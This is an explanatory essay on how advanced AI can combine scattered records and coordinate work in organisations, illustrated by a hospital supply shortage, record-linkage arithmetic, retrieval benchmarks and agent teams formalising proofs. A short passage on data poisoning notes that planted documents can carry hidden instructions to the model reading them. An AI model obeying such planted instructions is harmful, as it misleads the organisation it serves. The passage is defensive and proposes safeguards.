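# Advanced AI as a tool for processing data and coordinating action in large organisations

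## What organisations need information for, and what AI changes

Large organisations depend on information that no single member holds. Armies, companies and government offices collect more of it than their staff can read, and the people who decide often work far from the people who know the facts. Advanced AI, meaning AI systems able to do a wide range of skilled office, analytic and planning work, is relevant to both problems. It can read and join records on a scale that no human staff could match, and it can break a goal into tasks and carry out many of them. The US military already partly works this way, using its data and targeting software, the Maven Smart System.

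An invented example shows the ordinary form of the problem. A group of nine hospitals buys its consumables through one supply office. The maker of a common infusion line tells the office that deliveries will stop for six weeks. The hospitals use 200 of these lines a day, and the stock database shows 2,200, enough for eleven days. The buyer therefore orders 6,200 more from a second supplier, at four times the usual price. But another 4,000 are in the basement of one hospital, left there by a ward that closed in the spring. The storekeeper knows about them and reported them at the time, but she emailed a manager who has since left, and the database lists them under an old product code, as a different item. If the buyer had known about them, an order of 2,200 would have been enough.

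The buyer's job has six stages, and most organised work goes through the same ones:

1. Collect: gather facts from stock counts, forms, sensors and people.
2. Combine: bring facts from several sources into one account of the same people, objects or events. The technical name for this is data fusion.
3. Decide: choose a course of action.
4. Assign: divide it into tasks and give each to someone.
5. Act: carry the tasks out.
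6. Check: compare the result with the aim, and use the difference in the next round.

The supply office failed at combining information. The storekeeper had already collected her fact. After the mistake, the order was carried out correctly and on time, but most of it was a waste of money. A check would probably have found nothing wrong, since no ward ran out of supplies.

### Why facts stay where they are

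The classic explanation of the storekeeper's problem comes from an argument about planning whole economies. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) described useful knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", which has little to do with science or general rules. People on the spot have this knowledge but often find it hard to write down. His examples include a machine that stands partly idle, a cargo ship with room to spare, and a surplus stock that somebody could draw on when supplies fail. A central office cannot receive this knowledge as statistics, because compiling them means lumping together items that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide.

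The other half of his argument is that the person on the spot does not know what is happening elsewhere, and in a market, prices supply that information. When tin grows scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise on it without learning whether a mine closed or a new use appeared. The hospital basement had no such prices, so the storekeeper could not see that her 4,000 lines had quadrupled in value overnight.

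If her email had reached the buyer along with every other email that nine hospitals send, it might well have gone unread, because a person can read only so much. Herbert Simon, who worked on both economics and early AI, built a theory of organisations on this limit. *Rationality, bounded* (Simon, 2008) defines bounded rationality as rational choice that takes into account the decision-maker's limits "of both knowledge and computational capacity". *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) describes how people cope with such limits by setting a standard for what is good enough and searching until something meets it. A house seller who receives offers one at a time can set a minimum of $15,000 and take the first offer that reaches it. In chess, Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game allow about 10<sup>24</sup> variations, and by looking only for clearly winning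 positions he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100.

Collecting more data can therefore leave an office worse off. Simon wrote in a 1971 essay that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015).

### Hierarchy as a way to divide the reading

Organisations work around the limits of one mind by using many people, usually arranged in layers. Galbraith (1974), in *Organization Design*, started from Simon's limits and asked why uncertain work needs a different structure from routine work. Staff on a predictable task can follow rules and plans. The less they can know in advance, the more questions they must refer upwards during the work, until the managers above are overloaded. The organisation can then reduce the need to communicate, by holding spare stock or making its units self-sufficient,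 or increase its capacity to communicate, by investing in information systems and in direct contact between departments.

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, made the idea mathematical. He treated managers as information processors of limited capacity and measured efficiency by the number of processors and the delay between receiving information and acting on the decision. An example shows why layers appear. Suppose that 1,000 stock reports arrive at once, and that a person needs one minute to deal with a report or a subtotal. One reader takes 1,000 minutes. Ten clerks under one head take 110, because the clerks spend 100 minutes working in parallel and the head then spends ten adding up their subtotals. A hundred clerks under one head also take 110, because the clerks finish in ten minutes but the head has 100 subtotals to add. The extra clerks save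 no time because the head's span of control, the number of people who report to one manager, is too wide. Putting ten supervisors between the clerks and the head cuts the time to 30 minutes. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* finds in several related models that more managers can also cope with a faster flow of tasks.

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) describes a different role for the layers. Workers at the bottom learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest upwards, so that the few experts handle only the cases that need them. For example, a storekeeper can deal with a late van but passes a six-week stoppage to the buyer.

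This leaves open who should decide what. Decision rights are the authority to make a given kind of decision, and centralisation moves them from local units to headquarters or another central authority. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, by Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, considers a company with several divisions, whose decisions have to suit local conditions and also fit one another. The managers who know those conditions have interests of their own and choose what to report. Headquarters does have the clear advantage of needing fewer lines of communication. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, count n(n − 1) links when n units all deal with one another directly, and n when each deals only with a hub. For nine hospitals, that is 72 links compared with nine.

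### What AI adds at each stage

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools and acting on the results, whereas a simple chatbot answers questions. An agent that received the manufacturer's letter could search the stock records, find that two product codes refer to the same item, write to the storekeeper, book a van and confirm that the boxes arrived.

At the collecting stage, the gain comes from AI's ability to process material that no database holds in usable form, such as emails, scanned forms, photographs and recorded calls. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that AI systems can learn rules of thumb from transcripts of skilled staff at work, including rules the staff could not have put into words. This loosens Hayek's constraint, because headquarters can copy whatever local knowledge a machine records.

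The storekeeper's fact was lost at the combining step, which may also be where AI helps most. In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) repeat an old complaint that large organisations "do not know what they know". Papers in a Nebraska field office might matter a great deal to someone who could read them beside statistics from Florida and national data from Washington. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large bodies of text, can do much of this combining once the papers are machine-readable. They can also translate between departments. The US armed services use words so differently that the Department of Defense runs a Terminology Program to agree on definitions. Farrell and Shalizi warn, however, that some differences in vocabulary reflect real differences in how the services operate, and that a smooth translation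 can hide them until an operation goes wrong.

AI also loosens the limit on attention. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and Hitzig estimated that a model could consider several hundred to a couple of thousand pages at one time, with search tools to fetch the rest as needed.

To support decisions, an AI system can draw up and compare far more plans than a buyer could, covering every mix of transfers and purchases. But it cannot work out from the data how to rank the organisation's aims if nobody has ranked them. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of the Work Projects Administration, a US relief agency of the 1930s, which had to balance stimulating the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help, with no common measure for the two. Somebody in the hospital group likewise has to decide how many cancelled operations must be prevented to justify a given overspend. If nobody does, the software's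 default settings will determine the trade-off without anyone noticing.

AI changes assigning and acting because software can run as many copies. Each of Radner's clerks needs a salary and training, whereas a capable agent needs training only once. The organisation can then run as many copies as its computing budget allows, day and night, and one manager may oversee thousands of them. Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, concluded from this in 2025 that chief executives, whose orders lose fidelity at every layer of management, will soon say "jump" and have millions of agents ask "how high?" Farrell and Shalizi quote him and disagree. Following the political scientist Charles Lindblom, they hold that explicit command from the top accounts for perhaps a small part of coordination, and that staff achieve the rest by adjusting to one another.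 Agents might learn to do that too, but obedience alone would not be enough. Copies also share their faults, so a misreading that one clerk might make once can recur in every copy on the same day.

AI makes checking cheaper, so an agent can compare every delivery with its order, where an auditor would take a sample. But people still tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias), and people whose careers depend on a measure will still manipulate it. Chinese provincial officials adjusted their growth figures once their superiors began to base promotions on them, and Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to do the same to the documents that a language model reads.

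### What each kind of summary loses

An AI system that helps at any of these stages works from a simplified picture that keeps the features that seem to matter and drops the rest. Farrell and Shalizi call this a coarse-graining. They group AI with markets and bureaucracies, older arrangements that also made large societies manageable by simplifying them. All these simplifications are lossy, meaning nobody can rebuild the original from the summary.

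A price summarises a vast amount of detail about production and demand, but leaves out costs to outsiders. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of carbon emissions. Officials work from categories and statistics, and miss what these leave out. Before 2008, for example, central banks followed a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building.

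The losses rarely fall evenly. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain merchants sorted wheat into broad grades so that buyers could trade it unseen. The grades made a national market possible, but they also let grain elevator owners buy from farmers and mix good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for the better grade. The farmers felt robbed but had great trouble explaining how.

It is harder to say what an AI model loses. Its makers train it to do well on average, so it tends to do worst on cases that are new or rare in its training data. Farrell and Shalizi cite a 2019 comparison in which an official uses an odd case to refine her understanding of the rule, while an algorithm applies the boundary it already has, sometimes with great confidence. They also cite a 2024 argument that automated analysis of public comments finds common themes but misses valuable, unexpected remarks.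 Both predate the current models, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the gap to narrow as systems learn to generalise from fewer examples. The older work therefore cannot show how much today's systems lose on rare cases, which would have to be measured.

The opacity of language models looks like the more lasting difficulty. Anyone can read the categories on a government form and see what is missing, but a language model provides no comparable list, so it is hard to compensate for whatever the model ignores. This problem would remain even if Farrell and Shalizi are wrong in their wider forecast that AI cannot replace bureaucracy, because a far more capable system would still act on a selection of the facts.

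### Two risks that can come apart

Better information can strengthen an organisation against others, and it can shift power among the people inside it. Institutional advantage is an organisation's superior ability to achieve its aims against rivals or against those meant to check it. Its extreme form is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Concentrated control within an institution is a separate danger, in which a few people come to direct it without needing many staff to cooperate.

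Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a formal model to ask when central control is worthwhile. They predict larger firms and more concentrated industries, which would change the relation between organisations, and less autonomy for local managers, which would change relations inside them. Either kind of change could happen without the other. A hospital group might use AI to outdo every competitor in its region while its doctors kept their full say over purchasing. A ministry might do its work no better than before while its minister used agents to replace the officials who used to object.

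The storekeeper's case shows how the two can also occur together. Hayek observed that an organisation can use local knowledge only if the person who holds it makes the decisions that depend on it or actively cooperates in them, which gives the storekeeper a small amount of power. Once a system has recorded what she knows, the hospital group saves money and can manage without her consent. Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that AI will prove less useful for control from the top than critics fear, partly because leaders cannot adjust such opaque models precisely. But opacity also hampers resistance, because staff and citizens who lose out may find it as hard as the grain farmers did to say what the system is doing to them.

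## How AI joins scattered records into one usable picture

The hospital buyer did not know that 4,000 infusion lines were in a basement, listed under an old product code. To tell the buyer this, a data system has to take in the records, extract facts from them, work out which records refer to the same thing, fit the facts into a common description, check who may see them, find the ones relevant to the question, and give an answer or raise an alert. An error at any step carries into later steps.

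Military staffs built such systems long before language models. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes one that the US National Security Agency deployed in Iraq in 2007 against improvised bombs. It combined intercepted signals with satellite images, material from raids and reports from the ground, and processed them inside the country. Information that used to take days or weeks to reach the troops then arrived in hours or even minutes.

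### Taking records in and extracting facts

Ingestion brings stock databases, mailboxes, scanned forms and sensor feeds into one store, where each item should have a record of its origin and date. The usual failure is a gap that nobody notices. A feed stops, or nobody connects the mailbox of a manager who has left, and the store still looks complete. Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System, encountered this problem early. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar*, Sankar recalls that the first product assumed customers had already integrated their data. All of them said they had, but he found "a complete mess". He adds that connections that work on the first day decay over the years.

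Extraction turns this material into facts, such as the item, quantity, place and date in the storekeeper's email. Older software needed a fixed form or a rule for each way of wording things, whereas language models can read free text. They can still misread a number, and a wrong number in a column looks like any other. Layout can also cause problems. Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, tested AI assistants on manuals for factory machines, where much of the safety information is in tables, diagrams and warning labels that plain text extraction can miss. Models that also process images can recover some of it, but the processing costs more.

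### Deciding which records belong together

Record linkage means deciding whether two entries in different databases refer to the same person or thing. A false link can put one patient's allergies on another patient's chart, and a missed link can hide stock stored in a basement. Military files have the same weakness. A note about a school in Minab, Iran, had not been linked to other records before the school was struck.

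The standard statistical method for matching records dates from 1969, when Fellegi and Sunter's *A Theory for Record Linkage* set out a rule for classifying each pair of records as a link, a non-link or a possible link. The organisation first chooses what rates of false links and missed links it will tolerate. The software then scores each pair by how well its fields agree, links pairs above an upper threshold, rejects pairs below a lower one and sends the rest to a person. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for given error limits and given comparisons, no other rule leaves a smaller share of pairs undecided.

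The score depends on how often a field agrees when two records belong to one person, and how often it agrees by coincidence when they do not. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to linkage software from the UK Ministry of Justice, sets out the calculation in terms of odds. (The 1969 rule itself uses error rates, and the version with prior odds is a related Bayesian reading, as LIMSWiki's *Record linkage* explains.)

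Suppose a hospital wants to find a patient in a register of about a million people. Before any comparison, the odds that a given entry is the right one are 1 to 1,000,000. Birth dates agree in 98% of true pairs, because clerks make some typing errors, and in one false pair out of 25,000. Agreement is therefore 0.98 × 25,000 = 24,500 times as likely for a true pair. Surnames agree in 95% of true pairs and in one false pair out of 1,000, which gives a factor of 950. If both fields agree, the odds become:

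1/1,000,000 × 24,500 × 950 ≈ 23

That is about 23 to 1 in favour of a match, or a probability of 96%, which may seem safe enough for one patient. But governments that merge databases on whole populations can easily make a million links, and about 41,000 of them would be wrong at this quality. Agreement on a rare surname is stronger evidence because it is less likely to be a coincidence. If only one false pair in 20,000 shared the name, the factor would be 19,000, and a million such links would include about 2,100 errors.

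Leaving out the starting odds makes the same evidence look far stronger. Health Samurai's *Mathematical details*, the documentation for a patient-record matching product, warns that the product's score assumes even starting odds, so users should treat it as a ranking and not as a probability. In the example, such a score would be 0.99999996, and anyone who read it as a probability would expect one error in 23 million links.

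Multiplying the factors also assumes independence, meaning that among true pairs, and separately among false pairs, agreement on one field doesn't make agreement on another more likely. Twins break this assumption because they share a birth date and usually a surname. *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm* (Resnick, 2017) gives a more general reason to doubt it, which is that names vary by ethnicity, so two different people who share a first name are more likely to share a surname. Suppose the hospital adds first names with a factor of 95, which should cut the errors in a million links from 41,000 to about 450. If first names coincide five times as often among people who share a surname, about 2,250 errors will remain.

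Some records that match are never scored against each other. Two files of 100,000 records each make ten billion possible pairs, so the software usually compares only records that already agree on something, such as year of birth. If that year is mistyped in one record, the software misses the match.

People can check doubtful links, but this is slow. Checking a million links at a minute each would take about ten people a full year. With good software, most pairs don't need human review. Eustat's *Record Linkage*, a set of slides from the Basque statistics office, describes an operation in which 3,000 clerks needed six months and 5% of their matches were false. By 1990 computers made three quarters of the matches, 200 clerks finished the work in six weeks, and the false-match rate had fallen to 0.2%.

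Language models extend linkage to text that has no fields to compare. In *Follow the Entities*, Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues (2026) built a tool called CorpusMap, which picks out the people, projects and products mentioned in a company's documents. It attaches each mention to a known entity, creates a new entity or leaves the mention unresolved. These outcomes resemble those of the 1969 method, but they depend on a judgement of context and have no error limit chosen in advance.

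### A common description that software can act on

The linked facts then go into a shared data model, an agreed description of the objects an organisation deals with, how they relate and what actions are allowed on them. The result is a set of connected objects, such as an infusion line stored in a room that belongs to a hospital. This step fails when records use the same word for different things. If one hospital counts all stock on the shelf as "available" and another counts only stock that no ward has reserved, the total will be wrong even though every entry is correct.

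The actions in such a model let users act on the data as well as view it. The hospital group could define a "transfer" with rules that the sending hospital must keep five days' supply and the buyer must approve any transfer above 1,000 units. When the buyer approves one, the software lowers one stock count, raises the other and books a van. An ordinary dashboard would have shown the 4,000 lines, but the buyer would have had to arrange any transfers by email. An AI agent can use the same action under the same rules.

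Palantir sells this arrangement to armies and companies. Its head of global commercial, Ted Mabrey, told Stratechery that users can act in the same application that shows them the data, without working out how to make the change in SAP, a widely used business system. The software also stores each decision and its circumstances for use in training later models. Mabrey is describing his own company's product, and he leaves out a drawback. When users can act directly on the data they see, a false link between records can lead them to send a van to the wrong hospital, rather than only misinform them.

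Access permissions determine how much of the picture each person sees. The system uses the user's identity and the restrictions on each record to decide what to show. It can reveal restricted information, especially when it summarises. CorpusMap gathers what the documents contain about a person onto one page. Jeong and colleagues warn that this may combine scattered private details or expose documents to people with no right to see them. They suggest a separate map for each permission level, which means building and updating several. The system can also withhold too much. A buyer without access to the closed ward's files would get a total of 2,200 lines, with no indication that anything was missing.

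### Finding the right documents

Retrieval finds the records relevant to a question. If the facts are in a database, a language model can write the query, so the buyer can ask in plain English how many infusion lines the nine hospitals hold. But a faulty query still returns a number, such as 2,200 if it covers only the current product code.

Documents are harder to search. For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) generated about 500,000 emails, chat messages, tickets and files for a fictional software company and wrote 500 questions about them. They compared keyword search, vector search (which converts texts into lists of numbers to find similar meanings) and an agent that could run its own searches for up to ten minutes. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers in each case.

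| | Keyword search | Vector search | Search agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correct | 68.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Required facts included in the answer | 56.0% | 42.9% | 61.1% |
| Required documents found | 68.4% | 46.0% | 55.8% |
| Irrelevant documents returned per question | 9.0 | 9.3 | 2.0 |

Vector search did worst even on questions phrased to avoid the documents' own words. Sun and colleagues suspect that it handles internal codenames and acronyms poorly because it was trained on public text. When a question required every relevant document, only 35% to 40% of answers were correct with any of the three methods. The buyer's question is of this type, because missing one storeroom makes the total wrong. Keyword and vector search also found a smaller share of the relevant documents as the collection grew from 5,000 documents to the full set.

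The documents are synthetic and GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model, but later work with stronger models also found that difficulty finding the right documents limited accuracy. Jeong and colleagues tested 80 questions from the same benchmark, each requiring several documents, on a smaller collection of 2,819 documents. An agent using GPT-5.5 answered 62% correctly by searching the raw files and 74% with CorpusMap, which links documents that mention the same entity. With GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy rose from 67% to 81%. When the researchers supplied the right documents, GPT-5.5 scored 87% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80%, so GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well with CorpusMap as it did without having to search.

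Other ways of organising the files helped less than CorpusMap, and some did harm. One question was about a technical specification and an earlier draft, which were stored in different places. An agent using a tree of topics looked in several wrong branches and concluded that no such document existed. The agent with CorpusMap found both documents through a work item and a software component that they mentioned.

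### Searching or reading everything

Another option is to skip the search and give the model all the text at once. Models process text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and the context window is the number of tokens a model can take in at one time. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the window of GPT-5.6 Sol as 1.05 million tokens, more than enough for *War and Peace*. Half a million documents of 200 words each would fill over a hundred such windows, so a large organisation has to search collections of that size. For one patient's file or a shelf of manuals, it can either search or give the model everything.

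The 2026 measurements seem to disagree about whether it is better to give a model whole documents or only selected passages. Hamilton and colleagues asked two small models 162 safety questions about three machines. The models answered 73.1% correctly with all three manuals loaded (about 248,000 tokens) and 65.4% when a vector search picked out a few passages. Loading everything cost 26 times as much per question, about 12 cents compared with half a cent. In *SagaScale* (2026), a test on full-length novels, supplying the whole text also worked better if the model could handle the length, although every method became less accurate as the texts got longer.

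Belcak and colleagues got the opposite result when they put the long inputs into files and let the model open the parts it selected. Across seven sets of tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher than when it received the full input at once. GPT-5.6 Sol gained between 1 and 31 points. Estimated costs fell by a factor of at least four, and in one case by a factor of 233.

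The most likely explanation is that Hamilton's models had to answer from a single set of passages, whereas Belcak's could search again for anything the first search missed. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compared the two approaches with roughly equal amounts of text and found that the advantage also depended strongly on the model. Training can also make up for a small context window. In *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), a small model trained to work within a short context matched a frontier model with a million-token window on tests with long inputs. Repeated searching by a capable model therefore looks like the better default for large collections. Loading everything still makes sense for a small set of documents in which one missed passage could lead to an injury.

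### The answer, and how far to trust it

The last step turns the selected records into an answer or an alert. An alert goes out when a score crosses a threshold, for example when the hospitals' combined stock falls below ten days' supply. Staff learn to ignore alerts if the threshold is too sensitive, and hear about shortages too late if it is too lax.

Language models can write summaries that draw on many sources, but they leave things out. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests them on long, fragmented medical records of the kind that insurance reviewers read. Among late-2026 models, GPT-6.2 Sol had the best accuracy, at 98.9%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave complete answers most often, at 64.8%, but more than a third of those contradicted the record, so only 41.7% of its answers were both complete and free of contradictions. Claude Fable 5.2 did best on this combined measure, at 43.9%.

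Other errors come from records that were once true but are now out of date. The remedy is to date every fact, recheck it after a set time and update whatever depends on it. Jeong and colleagues found that adding new documents to their map improved answers to questions about those documents, even though the agent could already have found them in the raw files. Updating only the affected pages avoided much of the work of a full rebuild. Rechecking the facts takes more work because someone has to check them in person, for example by counting what is in the basement.

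Summaries tend to lose provenance, the record of where a fact came from. CorpusMap keeps it by tagging each key fact with its source document. Building the map for 2,819 documents cost up to $4,732 with GPT-5.5 and at most $75 with the cheapest model. With the cheapest model's map, GPT-5.5 still got nearly three quarters of the improvement it got from its own. At the same rates, mapping half a million documents would cost up to about $840,000 with GPT-5.5 or $13,000 with the cheapest model. Someone would still have to open the cited document to check that it supports the claim.

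Provenance also helps against data poisoning, the planting of false data to mislead a system or its users. Grossman and Goldman warn that an adversary can attack every step in building and using a machine-learning model. A forged delivery note might add nonexistent stock to the records, and a planted document can include hidden instructions to the model that reads it. An organisation can restrict who may add records and require two independent sources before the system acts. The second rule depends on provenance, because ten copies of one forged note would otherwise count as ten sources. These rules cause delay and the loss of true reports that only one person makes, such as the storekeeper's email.

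When sources conflict, a model may present one version as settled. On 20 questions about contradictory documents, Sun and colleagues found that 90% of answers were correct with keyword search, 80% with the agent and 60% with vector search. A safer system shows both versions with their dates or declines to answer, which leaves staff with more questions to settle themselves. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) provides 983 business test cases that score this caution, including whether a model reports that information is missing. Ordinary accuracy tests can penalise it. Hamilton and colleagues found cases where an automated judge marked an assistant wrong for correctly replying that the manuals did not contain the answer. An organisation that buys software based on such accuracy scores may end up with a system that guesses.

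## How a shared goal becomes tasks for people and AI agents

After the hospital buyer learns about the 4,000 infusion lines in the basement, nine hospitals still have to act on that information. Someone must state the group's goal, turn it into tasks for particular people or AI agents, and notice when those tasks aren't achieving it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. An organisation in control can change its goals, cope with obstacles, and run a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Its large goals contain smaller ones, which have to serve the goal above them without obstructing one another.

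### From a goal to a list of jobs

During the six-week stoppage, the hospital group might want every patient who needs an infusion line to get one, at the lowest reasonable cost. That goal is too loose to work on, so the group needs a measure to make it testable, for example that each hospital should end every day with at least five days' supply. According to the database, the group has to find, save or buy another 6,200 lines.

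The plan then breaks into tasks, some of which have to wait for others. An agent can search old emails and product codes in minutes, but a person has to open the cupboards. All nine storekeepers can count at the same time. The buyer can't decide how much to order until the counts are in, and nobody can book a van until they know where the boxes are. Each task needs an owner, a deadline and a test of whether it is finished.

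Checking means comparing the stock with the plan each evening. When the basement count comes in, the order falls from 6,200 to 2,200. If the manufacturer resumes deliveries after three weeks, the goal no longer applies, and somebody has to cancel whatever is still on order. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams*, which promotes the company's tools, describes people setting the strategy while agents carry out the work. The division is less clear in the hospital case, where an agent may well draft the plan while a storekeeper counts the stock.

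### How a team of agents divides the work

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an unusually large team of 1,000 agents that Anthropic ran on one mathematics problem. One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The prompt contained instructions for the lead to split the problem and hand out the parts, and for the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. The agents received no other guidance on how to organise themselves.

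The agents kept the state of the project in a shared database, where they claimed tasks, logged finished work and left notes that would outlast any one agent's memory. They submitted the work itself to Git, a system that stores shared files along with the history of every change, and a grading program tested each submission there.

Each agent worked on its own virtual computer without internet access. Anthropic had tried putting 100 agents on one machine, but more than half of those runs used up the machine's memory, disk space or processing power, and staff had to stop or restart them. A separate program checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and another reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

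A lead with helpers is one possible design. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five designs. It advises developers to start with the simplest one that could work, because some teams have chosen designs that they liked for sounding sophisticated.

### The arithmetic of coordination

If every agent may need to talk to every other, n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. That is 4,950 pairs for 100 agents and 499,500 for 1,000. If each agent deals only with a single hub, 100 agents need just 100 links. (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's figure of 72 links for nine hospitals counts each direction separately.)

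The lead agent can then become the bottleneck, as Radner's head clerk did. If it spent one minute on each of 999 helpers, one round would take almost 17 hours, whereas Martin's team finished its whole job in 28.7 hours. A shared database removes much of this communication, because a helper can look up the state of the project without asking anyone.

Communication between agents also has to improve results enough to justify the extra text it requires. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports Anthropic results in which coordinated teams found about as many software security flaws as agents working separately, for the same amount of generated text. The foundation expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where one agent can use what another has discovered.

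Small error rates compound over long jobs. Suppose each step goes right 99% of the time and one uncorrected error ruins the result. A job of 100 steps then succeeds with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. If checks catch 90% of the errors and the team fixes them, one step in 1,000 still has an error, and the chance of success rises to 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90%.

| Steps that must all be right | No checks | Checks catch 90% of errors | Checks catch 99% of errors |
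|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 29,511 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 5% |

The last row uses the number of theorems in a proof that Anthropic's agents wrote in August 2026. For a 90% chance that all of them were right, the error rate after checking could be no more than about one theorem in 280,000, which is far lower than human reviewers achieve.

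The table assumes that errors are independent and that checking is equally good at every step. A second check that catches 90% of the remaining errors would raise the 100-step figure from 90% to 99%, but a copy of the first checker would add nothing because it would miss the same errors. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warned in 2025 that agents built on similar models share weaknesses and may reinforce each other's mistakes instead of judging independently. For the hospital group, one person counting boxes is probably more useful than a tenth copy of the model that wrote the plan.

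### Two very long proofs

The best evidence that large agent teams can finish long jobs comes from formalising mathematics, which means rewriting a proof so that a computer can check every step. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a community project to formalise the theorem, and people expected the work to take years.

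Anthropic's agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, adds that they duplicated one another's work. The effort succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that maps each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and any other agent could use the map to find unproved parts that were ready to work on. Dozens of agents produced 13 million lines in Lean, a programming language for proofs.

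In the project described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and otherwise occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The paper's timeline shows the agents checking and replanning as they went. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, one agent found that a lemma estimated at a few days' work depended on a theorem estimated at months. On the fifth morning, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish another major part. That afternoon the estimate fell to between a few days and a week, and the agents finished it that evening.

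Martin's team of 1,000 later repeated the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. It was about nine times as fast as the first team, generated a third as much text and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. However, it had a newer model, and Anthropic gave it a list of 60 statements outlining the proof, along with 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. The repeat shows that a database and ordinary programming tools can be enough once somebody has outlined the proof. It is weaker evidence that the team could have produced the outline unaided.

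Axiom Math, an AI company, took on a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. Staff had given the agents an initial plan with 108 milestones, drawing on 139 papers and books. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published the plan in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

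The team had to change the plan because the published mathematics contained mistakes. Most were minor, but the team had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious involved an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step, and the team had to take another route. The work also produced a new result in group theory.

The Chinese newspaper report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes an earlier project on the same classification, in which FormaTheoria, a system from a team centred on Tsinghua University, had formalised four of the necessary theorems by August 2026. FormaTheoria runs independent tasks in parallel but makes changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. This made it 4.2 times as fast as it was without parallel tasks. Sequential work limits such gains. By Amdahl's law, if a quarter of a job has to be done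 in sequence, the whole job can't be made more than four times as fast, however many workers are added. FormaTheoria also records failed routes so that agents don't try them again, and it stops for human judgement when something looks doubtful.

### Why proofs suit such teams

A proof is unusually easy to divide into separate tasks. Once an agent has proved a statement, others can use it without reading the proof. A team of fallible agents can get 29,511 theorems right because Lean checks each proof quickly and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the agent sounds. A bad attempt wastes computing time but doesn't introduce errors into anyone else's work.

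The checker can be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a tiny, bogus proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Anthropic had also run its proof through two independent checking programs, which protects against a fault in any one of them.

A checker also tests only the statement it receives. If an agent translates a definition wrongly, Lean may accept a valid proof of a different statement. Anthropic therefore compared its final statement with the version in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. Most of the proof leading up to that statement is machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. The grader tested whether the proof was correct, but a correct proof can still be hard for people to read and reuse.

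Most office work has weaker checks than programming. Programmers can test every change to their software, though the tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. A purchasing plan may take six weeks to succeed or fail, and even then full shelves don't show whether the hospital overspent. An organisation can automate some checks, such as refusing an order that exceeds the budget or a transfer that leaves the sender short, but it can't automatically check whether the plan was good.

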